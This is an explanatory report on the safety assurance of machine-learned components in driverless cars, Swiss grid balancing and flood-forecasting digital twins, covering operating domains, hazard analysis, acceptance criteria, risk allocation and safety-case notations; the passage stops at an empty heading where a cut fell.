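# Safety assurance of AI in driverless vehicles, power grids and emergency-planning digital twins

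## What has to be assured, and why learned components are difficult

Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have done this for decades for reactors, railways, aircraft and oil platforms, where people wrote down in advance what each part should do. A growing number of machines now contain *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images or a model that forecasts the next hour's electricity demand. A learned component can hurt people when it is part of a *cyber-physical system*, one in which software senses and acts on physical things. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) lists medical devices, trains and delivery drones among the examples.

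### Three systems

The first example is a driverless car braking. Cameras and lidar (a laser range finder) supply measurements, learned components turn them into a picture of the surroundings, and a planner commands the brakes. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second, so no person could review the decision in time. On the driving automation scale used by ISO, the international standards body, a Level 4 car drives itself and handles its own failures under limited conditions.

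The second example is Switzerland's electricity grid. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the frequency at 50 hertz. A large deviation can damage equipment, disconnect power stations and, in extreme cases, black out wide areas (Swissgrid, *Swiss control power markets*). Swissgrid, the national grid operator, corrects imbalances by buying control energy, which means paying power plants, batteries or large consumers to change their output or demand. Between January and May 2025 it put an AI tool into operation that, according to Swissgrid (2026), decides what control energy the grid needs and activates it fully automatically. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. An earlier version only gave advice, and the control room hardly used it, partly because it took so much time to use. Swissgrid first brought in interns to increase its use, and then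 automated the step.

The tool uses a slower "manual" reserve first and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations, according to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*. Swissgrid (2026) reported 22% fewer activations of the automatic reserve in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and credited both the tool and better solar forecasts. This is good for costs, but it is weak evidence of what the tool would do on the one day in a year when the forecast is badly wrong.

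The third example is a city that keeps a *digital twin* of its river, a computer model of that particular river updated with data from its gauges. When a storm approaches, planners use the twin to predict where the water will be in six hours and decide which district to evacuate. A full physical simulation may take too long for this, so the twin may rely on a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation of the slow simulation. The twin can affect the physical world only through the planners' decisions, and they have hours to question its predictions.

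A wrong output from the car can kill someone within a second or two, and braking unnecessarily can cause a rear-end collision. One poor activation on the grid mostly costs money, because Swissgrid arranges its reserves in a cascade so that another is always ready; the danger is an error that persists and uses up the margin. An error in the digital twin can leave people in the path of a flood, or lead to the evacuation of a district that would have stayed dry. The slower systems give people time to check their outputs, but that does not necessarily make them easier to assure, because they also supply less experience. A fleet of cars brakes many thousands of times a day, so its developers soon learn of common mistakes. A given district may flood badly once in a generation, so the planner has almost no track record against which to check the twin.

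### Safety, assurance and the safety case

Automotive engineers define *safety* as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and treats a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context according to "valid societal moral concepts". People therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, even when the risk itself can be measured.

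The threshold, or *acceptance criterion*, should therefore be fixed before the results are known. It is the level of risk that the evidence must show the system has met. ISO's example is a rate of one accident in a given number of kilometres, which a developer derives from traffic statistics. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian whom its software has not detected. Any claim about hazards holds only inside the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For vehicles this is called the "operational design domain", and it includes the roads, the time of day, the weather and the car's own speed.

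*Assurance* is justified confidence that the risk is acceptable. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes it as the structured body of evidence that gives people grounds for trust. Safety and assurance do not always go together. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), who had spent years as a British offshore regulator, recalled well-run installations with poor paperwork, and poor installations whose paperwork suggested better conditions than inspectors found.

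A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim in the safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, if a developer claims that a detector works in all weather, the fact that every test image dates from summer is a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for the argument and generic templates for defeaters.

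Safety cases came into British law largely through accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the first requirement to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its revision in 1965. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that offshore operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). On the railways, a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988 contributed to the case for regulation, and privatisation, which split one operator into many, led to regulations in 1994.

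Safety cases displaced reliance on detailed rules. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes one such rule, a British regulation of 1965 that forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Under a safety-case regime, the operator is given a goal and has to work out how to meet it and defend the answer to a regulator. Wilkinson's best example is a 1970s oil platform to which a pipeline was later added. While preparing the safety case, its operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. A general rulebook was unlikely to mention that pipe. Detailed rules did not disappear, though, and Wilkinson points out that Cullen wanted both detailed rules and goals. Regulators did not adopt safety cases on the basis of measured results, and Sujan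 and colleagues found no empirical evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives.

Carmakers are now going through a similar change. For driver assistance, a manufacturer could more or less assemble the documents each standard requires and call the result a safety case. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that this is no longer enough for automated driving, because the vehicle works in an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time.

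### Broken parts, and parts that are not good enough

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip in a brake controller that prevents a car from slowing down. Safety engineers have dealt with this kind of harm the longest. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262 is the standard for road vehicles. Engineers model the system, work out how each part might fail, trace the effects, and add measures that detect or tolerate the fault. This procedure assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended.

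In an example from ISO 21448, a car's automatic emergency braking software mistakes a motorway road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard. Nothing has broken, and a replacement unit would do the same at the same sign. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk of this sort the *safety of the intended functionality*. It calls the circumstance that sets off the mistake a *triggering condition* and the weakness behind it a *functional insufficiency*. The weakness can also lie in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

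ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but the distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies also applies elsewhere. A stuck river gauge is a fault, whereas a surrogate model that underestimates a surge higher than any in its training runs has a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency is harder to handle because it sets off no alarm. Burton and McDermid object that the standard requires developers to argue that few unknown triggering conditions remain, but gives no guidance on how to set a number for "few".

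A system can be safe even if one of its components is weak. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A car with a mediocre detector may be safe if something else catches the detector's mistakes. A *runtime monitor*, a separate check that watches the learned component in operation and can overrule it, could do this. The system then also needs a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour, such as pulling over, that it switches to when it cannot safely continue. Engineers call this pairing the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module hands control to a simple verified component when the system nears the edge of the safe region. *GURU* (2026) extends this architecture to a hierarchy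 of AI agents.

### What learning changes

Conventional assurance depends on knowing how things fail. Troubitsyna and colleagues write that engineers have used the physics of hardware and the logic of software to build validated theories of what to control and what to test. No such theory exists yet for learned models, and the seminar concluded that until one does, they should be used only in functions whose failure people are prepared to accept. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are more hopeful in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They argue that existing safety processes still apply but need supplementing where machine learning is used for perception and decision-making, and they present an approach for doing so. In both views, the difficulty begins with the specification.

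Developers use learning because nobody can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian from an array of pixels. They collect labelled examples instead and use these in place of a specification. In ordinary software, a team can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, as the aviation standard DO-178C requires. With a trained network, the team can trace a requirement only as far as the training process and the weights. This loss of traceability is the real problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report on neural networks to the effect that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical. A network with frozen weights still normally gives equal outputs for equal inputs, although the same work holds that networks break this rule.

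*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems and found relatively few stated requirements for sensing, perception and neural components, even in fields where they matter most. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to draft the missing requirements, but warns that a well-formed formula can still misstate what people wanted.

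Learned components are also harder to test. In an ordinary program, one test can represent many inputs because they all take the same branch through the code. Testers therefore usually measure how many of the program's statements their tests execute, since, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains, executing more statements gives a better chance of reaching a faulty one. A typical image network performs the same sequence of operations on every picture, so a single test executes nearly all the code but provides almost no assurance. Testers also cannot try every input. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Most are noise, but no one can list those that are not. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds two further obstacles: there is no independent source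 of right answers and no clear point at which to stop testing.

Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by counting activated neurons in place of executed statements. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that in preliminary experiments these counts showed no significant correlation with a network's performance or its robustness to attack. Better counts may not help much, the paper argues, because a test set that activates everything the network learned may still miss the same cases as the training set. A network's behaviour between the tested points therefore remains unknown in a way that a program's does not, because an engineer can read the program's branches.

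Errors cluster in particular groups and conditions, which makes them harder to accept than random errors would be. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, sorts test images into slices such as night, glare, dense crowds and people half hidden by vehicles, so that a good average does not hide poor performance on one slice. As a hypothetical example, a detector might miss 1% of pedestrians overall but 30% of those who are half hidden at night. If that group made up 2% of pedestrians, the detector would miss only about 0.4% of everyone else, and its overall miss rate would still look acceptable.

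Because misses cluster, repeated observations also give less protection than they would if misses were independent. With independent misses, a 1% miss rate per camera frame would make ten misses in a row a one in 10^20 event. But the glare that hides a child in the first frame is still there in the tenth. *CUBICS* (2026) starts from the objection that single overall figures hide this clustering, and estimates performance situation by situation instead. Running identical copies of a component does not help either, because they share the same weakness. *GURU* cites the same problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern about digital controls failing together is a software fault common to every copy.

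Choosing which slices to examine is a judgement. Hüger keeps small and distant pedestrians as a separate slice, while *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) removes the smallest pedestrians, partly because they are usually far away and partly because their effect would mask the others. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) objects that the usual benchmark score can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. As slices get narrower, such as a child behind a van at dusk in rain, the number of test images in each falls towards zero. These narrow slices are likely places for a *rare failure*, one that is dangerous but so infrequent that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it.

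Finally, learned components are difficult to recheck after an update. When programmers change one module, they can usually work out which others it affects and retest those, but retraining can change every weight in a neural network. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a new model with a lower total error may still get inputs wrong that the old model got right, which researchers call negative flips. If the old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and the new one gets 9,700, the gain of 200 may consist of 300 corrected errors and 100 new ones. The totals don't show whether the new errors involve distant figures or children at a crossing.

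*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes negative flips, where an update breaks a previously correct answer, partly to thin margins: a slight shift of the decision boundary can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. These failures are harder to predict than to explain. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studied language models answering test questions rather than driving systems, found no signal that reliably identifies in advance which answers an update will break. This matters for *in-service monitoring*, the collection and analysis of safety data after release. If a model drives a million kilometres without incident and is then retrained, the developer needs an argument for why any of that evidence applies to the new model.

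## Setting the operating domain, the hazards and the acceptable risk

Before collecting evidence about any version of a model, a developer has to decide where the system will work, what could go wrong there and how much risk people will accept. These decisions determine what counts as evidence. For example, a million safe kilometres on dry suburban streets provide little evidence that a car is safe if its operating domain includes freeways at night.

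### Writing down the domain

California's rules include geographic area, roads, speeds, weather and hours in a car's operating domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) specifies these for the company's driverless taxis. The taxis may drive on freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, and the speed range covers every speed limit. They may drive at any hour and in any rain or fog, but need a human driver when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. A map marks the permitted area.

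This domain grew in steps. An earlier permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) covered only parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the DMV's later approvals, which added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025 and further areas in November 2025. The Commission regulates the passenger service, while the DMV decides whether the cars may use public roads. The DMV issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which is close to ISO's definition of safety.

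California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that it has a process for updating its maps as roads change. The manufacturer must also list the conditions in which its cars cannot operate reliably and describe how the cars respond when they encounter one. Finally, it must certify that it designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operating domain.

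That last promise is easy to keep for a boundary on a map, because the car knows its position and can refuse the route. Weather is much harder, since snow can start in the middle of a trip. Loba and colleagues treat some exits from the domain as inevitable and work through the argument a developer would need, using a truck that may drive on motorways and slip roads but not in heavy snowfall. The truck has to measure the road type and snowfall correctly, recognise when they are outside the permitted values, and then carry out its fallback, which the car industry calls a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. If it underestimates the snowfall, it keeps driving in weather it cannot handle, without starting the manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how often the truck misses heavy snowfall, and how often a manoeuvre, once triggered, ends in a safe stop.

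Their starting template had no claim linking the recognition of an exit to the manoeuvre, so they had to add one. The gap matters in practice. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected a possibly impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

Waymo's published domain includes freeways and does not mention roadworks, so the car has to handle a freeway with a closed lane. The company could exclude roadworks, and it reserves the right to restrict driving around certain road features. But a car that relies on its own sensors can stay out of roadworks only if it recognises them, and a car that reliably recognised them would have much less need of the exclusion. An exclusion helps most when the operator can check the boundary in some other way, such as with a dependable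 feed of closures from the road authority. The DMV chose a boundary that can be checked on any map when it barred driverless Waymos from all California freeways in November 2026, after repeated entries into roadworks, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported.

### One hazard, two methods

The car industry usually starts with *hazard analysis and risk assessment*, the procedure in ISO 26262. Engineers pair a hazard, such as "the car enters a freeway lane closed for roadworks", with a situation, such as a 65 mph freeway at night with workers on foot behind the cones, and rate the pair on three scales.

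Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car hitting a worker at freeway speed is S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a car is in the situation, regardless of how often it fails there. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm. The collision with the worker is C3 because nobody is at the wheel and a worker facing the other way has no time to jump.

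The three ratings together give an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. With S3 and C3 fixed, E2 gives level B, E3 gives C and E4 gives D. The level therefore depends on exposure, which engineers could reasonably disagree about. A private motorist may pass an active night closure a few times a year, which suggests E2, while a robotaxi that works the freeways every night may pass one on most shifts, which suggests E4. The controllability scale is also much less useful here, because it was meant to give credit for an alert driver, and without one a large share of serious hazards are rated C3.

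ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, which do not include a car misreading traffic cones. ISO 21448 covers such cases with a coarser filter, summarised in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). Engineers ask whether people can generally control the hazard and whether it is harmless. If neither is true, the behaviour that causes it stays in the analysis, as driving into a closed lane does. Because the analysis is not limited to the operating domain, a developer cannot drop the hazard simply by excluding roadworks from that domain.

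The result is a safety goal ("the car must not enter a closed lane") and a level of rigour, but neither explains why a car would enter one. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from that question and treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers first draw a diagram of who controls what. For a driverless car, a planner commands the steering and brakes, perception and maps inform the planner, remote staff can advise the car, and the operator decides which roads the fleet uses. Engineers then check each command for four ways it could be unsafe.

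| Unsafe control action | Example for the closed lane | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A needed command is missing | The planner never orders a lane change out of the closing lane | Perception takes the cones for roadside clutter |
| A command is given that causes the hazard | The planner steers through a gap in the cones | It is avoiding debris or a stopped car in the open lane |
| A command comes too early or too late | The lane change starts after the first cones | A truck hid the warning signs |
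| A command lasts too long or ends too soon | The car keeps to freeway speed inside the closure | The software cannot tell that the car is already inside |

Waymo said in its June 2026 recall notice that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. These two causes match the first two rows. Jacobs reported in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that the planned remedy included better recognition that a car is already inside a closure, which matches the last row.

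Hazard analysis and risk assessment tends to miss causes like the one in the second row. Perception, steering and brakes may all work as specified, and the car can still end up among the workers because the planner weighed one danger wrongly against another. STPA also covers people outside the car, such as a remote assistant who approves a path between the cones or an operator who never passes on a closure notice. It also prompts analysts to consider what the car should do once it is inside, where stopping, the usual minimal risk manoeuvre, would leave an obstacle among the workers and their machinery.

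STPA can produce a long list of unsafe commands, but it doesn't rank them, so it doesn't show whether stale maps or misread cones deserve more of the budget. It also finds nothing about a controller that the engineers left off the diagram. Ratings of severity, exposure and controllability give a rough ranking. It makes sense to use these ratings to decide how much rigour each hazard deserves, and STPA to write the requirements. However, the ratings describe one car in one situation, so they miss mistakes that happen across a fleet. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same night, as seven Waymos did in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026.

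### How much risk is acceptable

An integrity level sets how carefully engineers work. To decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, the developer also needs an acceptance criterion. There are several kinds, and the same car can meet one and fail another.

One criterion for acceptable risk is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a test of this kind. The test's advantage is that courts and the public already judge drivers this way, one event at a time. No careful driver passes a line of cones at 65 mph, so the closed-lane hazard fails the test whatever the fleet's average record. But crash records include drunk and exhausted drivers, and nobody keeps separate statistics on careful ones, so engineers have to model a careful driver and defend their assumptions about reaction time and attention. The test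 may also be too lenient for a machine, because a car whose lidar works in the dark could avoid some collisions that no careful human could.

A second kind requires a net reduction in harm compared with human driving, which the industry calls a *positive risk balance*. Developers can calculate this kind. Betschinske and colleagues interpret an ISO 21448 example on automatic emergency braking as a positive risk balance, because the brakes must not cause more rear-end collisions than they could prevent. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles drive 600 billion km and have 200,000 such collisions, that is one per 3 million km, and with a safety factor of two the system may brake without cause at most once in 6 million km. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is strict because many unnecessary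 stops cause no collision, but also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

Requiring only a net reduction in harm allows harm to move from one group to another. A fleet that prevented a hundred drunk-driving deaths but killed twenty road workers would pass. The human average is also a low bar. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the accident rate of an average German driver at about 10^-5 per hour, and expect that developers will in practice have to outperform good drivers.

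The principle of *as low as reasonably practicable*, long established in British safety law, requires a developer to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty still applies once a car is safer than human drivers. If sending every closure notice to every car is cheap, the developer has to do it. The principle also works where no human benchmark exists, as with a flood model. But someone has to put a price on a life, and what counts as reasonably practicable changes with the technology available. The principle is particularly hard to apply to learned components, because a team can always collect more training data but cannot predict well how much safer it would make the system. Used alone, the principle would also tolerate a high risk that is expensive to reduce, so regulators usually combine it with an upper limit.

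The last kind is a fixed failure rate. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, which for continuously operating functions run from level 1 (10^-6 to 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour) to level 4 (10^-9 to 10^-8). Engineers know the target before they design anything and can divide it among components. However, the standard applies these rates only to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. For design mistakes, which do not occur at random, it prescribes working methods instead. A network that overlooks people in glare has a design mistake, so a team can assign it level 3, but the standard provides no way to measure whether it meets that level.

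For a driverless car, the most defensible criterion combines a numerical risk ceiling based on human crash statistics, a duty to reduce risk further where practicable, and the careful-driver test for individual incidents. Other systems need different criteria. Grid operators require the network to survive the loss of any single component (the N-1 rule), and emergency planners have to choose the predicted flood level at which they evacuate.

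### Dividing the risk among components

The team that builds the pedestrian detector can use a risk limit for the whole car only when someone gives that team a share of it. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. The allocation below gives the detector a tenth of the total and assumes that the car averages 30 mph and meets 100 pedestrians an hour who matter to its driving.

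| Step | Deaths allowed |
|---|---|
| Whole car, per mile | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| Whole car, per hour at 30 mph | 3.3 × 10^-7 |
| Pedestrian detection, per hour (one tenth) | 3.3 × 10^-8 |
| Pedestrian detection, per encounter (100 an hour) | 3.3 × 10^-10 |

If every missed pedestrian died, the detector could miss at most one in 3 billion. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would tighten each figure by 10%. The tenth and the hundred encounters are assumptions, and each could easily be several times too high or too low.

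Detectors that look at one camera frame at a time typically miss between 1% and 10% of clearly visible pedestrians on public benchmarks. Even 1% is 30 million times the allowance. Part of this gap arises because benchmarks measure misses in single frames rather than whole encounters, and count people too far away to matter yet. Most misses also do not kill anyone. Popov and colleagues model a hazard that the car may detect in time, detect late or overlook, and in their model some overlooked hazards resolve themselves, for example because the car ahead speeds up again. If one missed pedestrian in 50 is hit, and one in ten of those dies, the allowance rises 500-fold, to 1.7 × 10^-7 per encounter, or one miss in 6 million. A single-frame miss rate of 1% is still 60,000 times too high.

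Tracking software partly compensates for missed detections by linking detections from frame to frame, so the car can keep following a person whom the detector briefly loses. It helps much less with a person the detector has not yet found, because a detector that misses someone in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next.

Several sensors help more, since lidar works in the dark and radar works in fog. The correct calculation for three of them is:

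P(all miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera missed) × P(radar misses, given that both missed)

Suppose that camera, lidar and radar, each with tracking, each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. Multiplying the three rates gives 10^-12, which is 300 times better than the strict allowance. But this calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and some conditions affect several at once. A parked van can hide a child from all three, and heavy rain degrades both camera and lidar. A single network may also combine the three signals, and it will have its own weaknesses. If lidar misses one in 100 of the people the camera missed, and radar misses one in ten of those both missed, the combined rate is 10^-7. This is 300 times worse than the strict allowance and only just inside the relaxed one.

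The developer therefore needs to know the conditional rates, which are hard to measure. If the camera misses one person in every 10,000 encounters, that is one miss every 100 hours of driving. Collecting 1,000 misses takes 100,000 hours, or 3 million miles, and lidar would also have missed the person in only about ten of them. The car's log may not show those ten, because neither sensor recorded a person, so someone has to find them another way, such as by reviewing the video.

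Braking margin gives the car time to recover from a late detection. At 30 mph, with a half-second delay and firm braking of 6 m/s², a car stops in about 22 metres. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 60 metres, the car has nearly three seconds to spare. A figure used by Popov and colleagues implies that, in fast driving between intersections, a car that overlooks a hazard takes 0.8 seconds on average to notice it or crash, so a three-second margin would outlast many such lapses. But the margin tends to shrink in the same encounters in which the sensors fail. The child behind the van appears at 15 metres, and rain that blurs the camera also lengthens the braking distance, so a developer cannot treat the margin as another independent factor either.

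A hazard like the closed lane needs its own share of the acceptable risk, because safety can vary between the operating conditions of a single domain, as Popov and colleagues found. A hundredth of the whole car's allowance would be 3.3 × 10^-9 deaths per hour. If a car with that limit passed one closure every ten hours, and one wrongful entry in 1,000 killed someone, it could enter at most one closed lane in every 30,000 it passed. If one entry in 100 killed someone, the limit would be one in 300,000. The operator can count the closures from its fleet's logs, but the chance that an entry kills someone is a guess until it has evidence from simulation or from past crashes at roadworks.

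## Writing the safety case and looking for its weak points

In a safety case, the developer shows that the system meets its acceptance criteria, such as at most one wrongful entry in every 30,000 closed lanes. The supporting documents can run to thousands of pages, and readers easily lose track of which test report supports which claim. Engineers therefore set out the argument separately, usually in one of two notations.

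### Two notations for an argument

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents an argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A *goal* is a claim. A *strategy* explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a *solution* points to evidence, such as a test report. *Context* defines the scope of a claim or the meaning of its words. An *assumption* is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a *justification* gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or a line of reasoning. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath them, so one careless assumption near the top weakens the whole argument.

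*Claims-Argument-Evidence* (CAE) has only three elements, which are claims, the evidence that supports them, and arguments that explain the links. Bloomfield and colleagues, who use CAE for their templates, restrict authors to five kinds of step. An author may split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim about something else, make a vague claim precise, calculate or prove a value, or attach evidence. Each step also needs a *side claim*, which states why the supporting material is enough to establish the claim. A GSN author can put the same statement in a strategy or a justification, but a diagram without either is still valid. The choice of notation probably matters less than whether authors write these side claims down.

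Neither notation guarantees that an argument is sound, as the GSN standard points out, since a diagram can set out a bad argument as neatly as a good one.

### The closed-lane claim, from top to bottom

A developer could set out the claim about closed freeway lanes in GSN as follows.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The car does not enter closed freeway lanes |
| Context | Freeways in the operating domain, at any hour and in any permitted weather. "Does not enter" means at most one entry per 30,000 closures passed |
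| Justification | This limit keeps the hazard within its share of the whole car's risk, if one entry in 1,000 kills someone |
| Assumption | Road crews mark every closure with advance signs and a line of cones |
| Strategy | Argue from what the car must do as it approaches a closure, and check the result against its record |
| Recognition goal | The car recognises which lane is closed at least 250 metres before the first cone |
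| Solution | Detection results on recorded closures, sorted by light, weather and layout |
| Planning goal | Once the car has recognised a closure, its planner leaves the lane or stops before the cones |
| Solution | Results from simulated closures with debris or a stopped car in the open lane |
| Record goal | The car has stayed within the limit on real roads |
| Solution | Driving logs of closures passed, with human review |

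No amount of testing can rule out another entry, so the top goal can be established only with its context, which turns it into a claim about a rate that evidence can support. The 250 metres in the recognition goal give a car at 65 mph between eight and nine seconds to change lanes. That goal needs its own long argument about the trained model and its data.

The table has no goal about a car that is already inside a closure, although Waymo's recall covered that situation. Such a goal would not support the claim that the car stays out. It belongs beside that claim, with both under a higher claim that closures do not expose road workers to unreasonable risk. Much of the practical value of drawing the diagram is that writers discover when good evidence supports a different claim from the one they had in mind.

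### What a driverless-vehicle case has to cover

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what such a safety case should contain. It requires a case that is compelling, comprehensible and valid, but leaves the format to the developer. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes the standard's method as a series of prompts of the form "have you considered this?". According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026), the case has to cover the vehicle, the infrastructure and the developer's processes, with guidance on driving functions, testing, the qualification of software tools and safety culture. The standard also covers refuelling, towing and maintenance. For the closed-lane claim, a developer would also have to defend the simulator that produced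 the planning results and any road-authority data that the cars use.

ISO/TS 5083 focuses more on how to design, verify and validate an automated driving system. Mudunuri and colleagues write that it stresses layered verification and monitoring after release. A draft of the document required an explicit acceptance criterion for each known source of harm. UL 4600 is therefore most useful for finding topics that a case has left out, and ISO/TS 5083 for deciding what to do and measure during development. A developer could address every topic in both documents and still have a weak argument about closed lanes.

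The standards leave the structure of the case open, and Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's structure, which sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into the car.

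For each evaluation method, Waymo states an acceptance criterion, then argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the car meets it. Separating these sub-claims is useful because a car can meet a criterion that is too lenient. Waymo also records what each method covers: how severe the harm could be, whether the car starts the conflict or responds to it, which driving ability is involved, whether the car's systems are degraded, and whether the result concerns single events or averages.

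Recording which situations each method covers makes gaps in the evidence visible. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests compare the car with a model of an attentive human driver, but only in conflicts that other road users start. A car that drives into a closed lane has started the conflict itself, so even good results in these tests provide no evidence about how the car handles closed lanes.

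*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) later described how Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its software. The company reviews twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity, improper stops and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The expert responsible for each method reports to a steering committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as a limit on the fleet's mileage or a staged rollout.

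No criterion formally outranks the others. The board combines them by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues think such different risks cannot at present be added up in a fully numerical way. A closed-lane hazard could fall under the criteria for traffic rules, high-severity scenarios or field safety, but because they publish no targets, outsiders cannot tell what limit Waymo had set for it before its cars entered closures in 2026.

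Wagner and Carlan, of the consultancy Edge Case Research, made the first nine levels of their argument public. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operating domain, and three pillars support it. "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety culture and management, "Engineer It Right" covers hazard analysis, design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers controls and monitoring in service. The argument includes "Live It Right" because a developer has too little operating data before release to prove a low crash rate, so readers have to rely partly on how the developer works. Under one rule in this pillar, a developer may not justify low initial standards by saying that later updates will fix the bugs.

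Wagner and Carlan also attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims, to show when a claim that was supported by evidence before release might be false. For closed lanes, the developer could count both entries and late recognitions, which are more common and would give an earlier warning. Wagner and Carlan want the case to be "live", with links that automatically flag every claim affected by a change to the system. This would help after retraining, which can cast doubt on all the old detection results, but they acknowledge that building a live case takes time. The public levels deal mostly with processes and standards, so a developer could adopt them all without writing anything about closed lanes.

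### Attacking the claim

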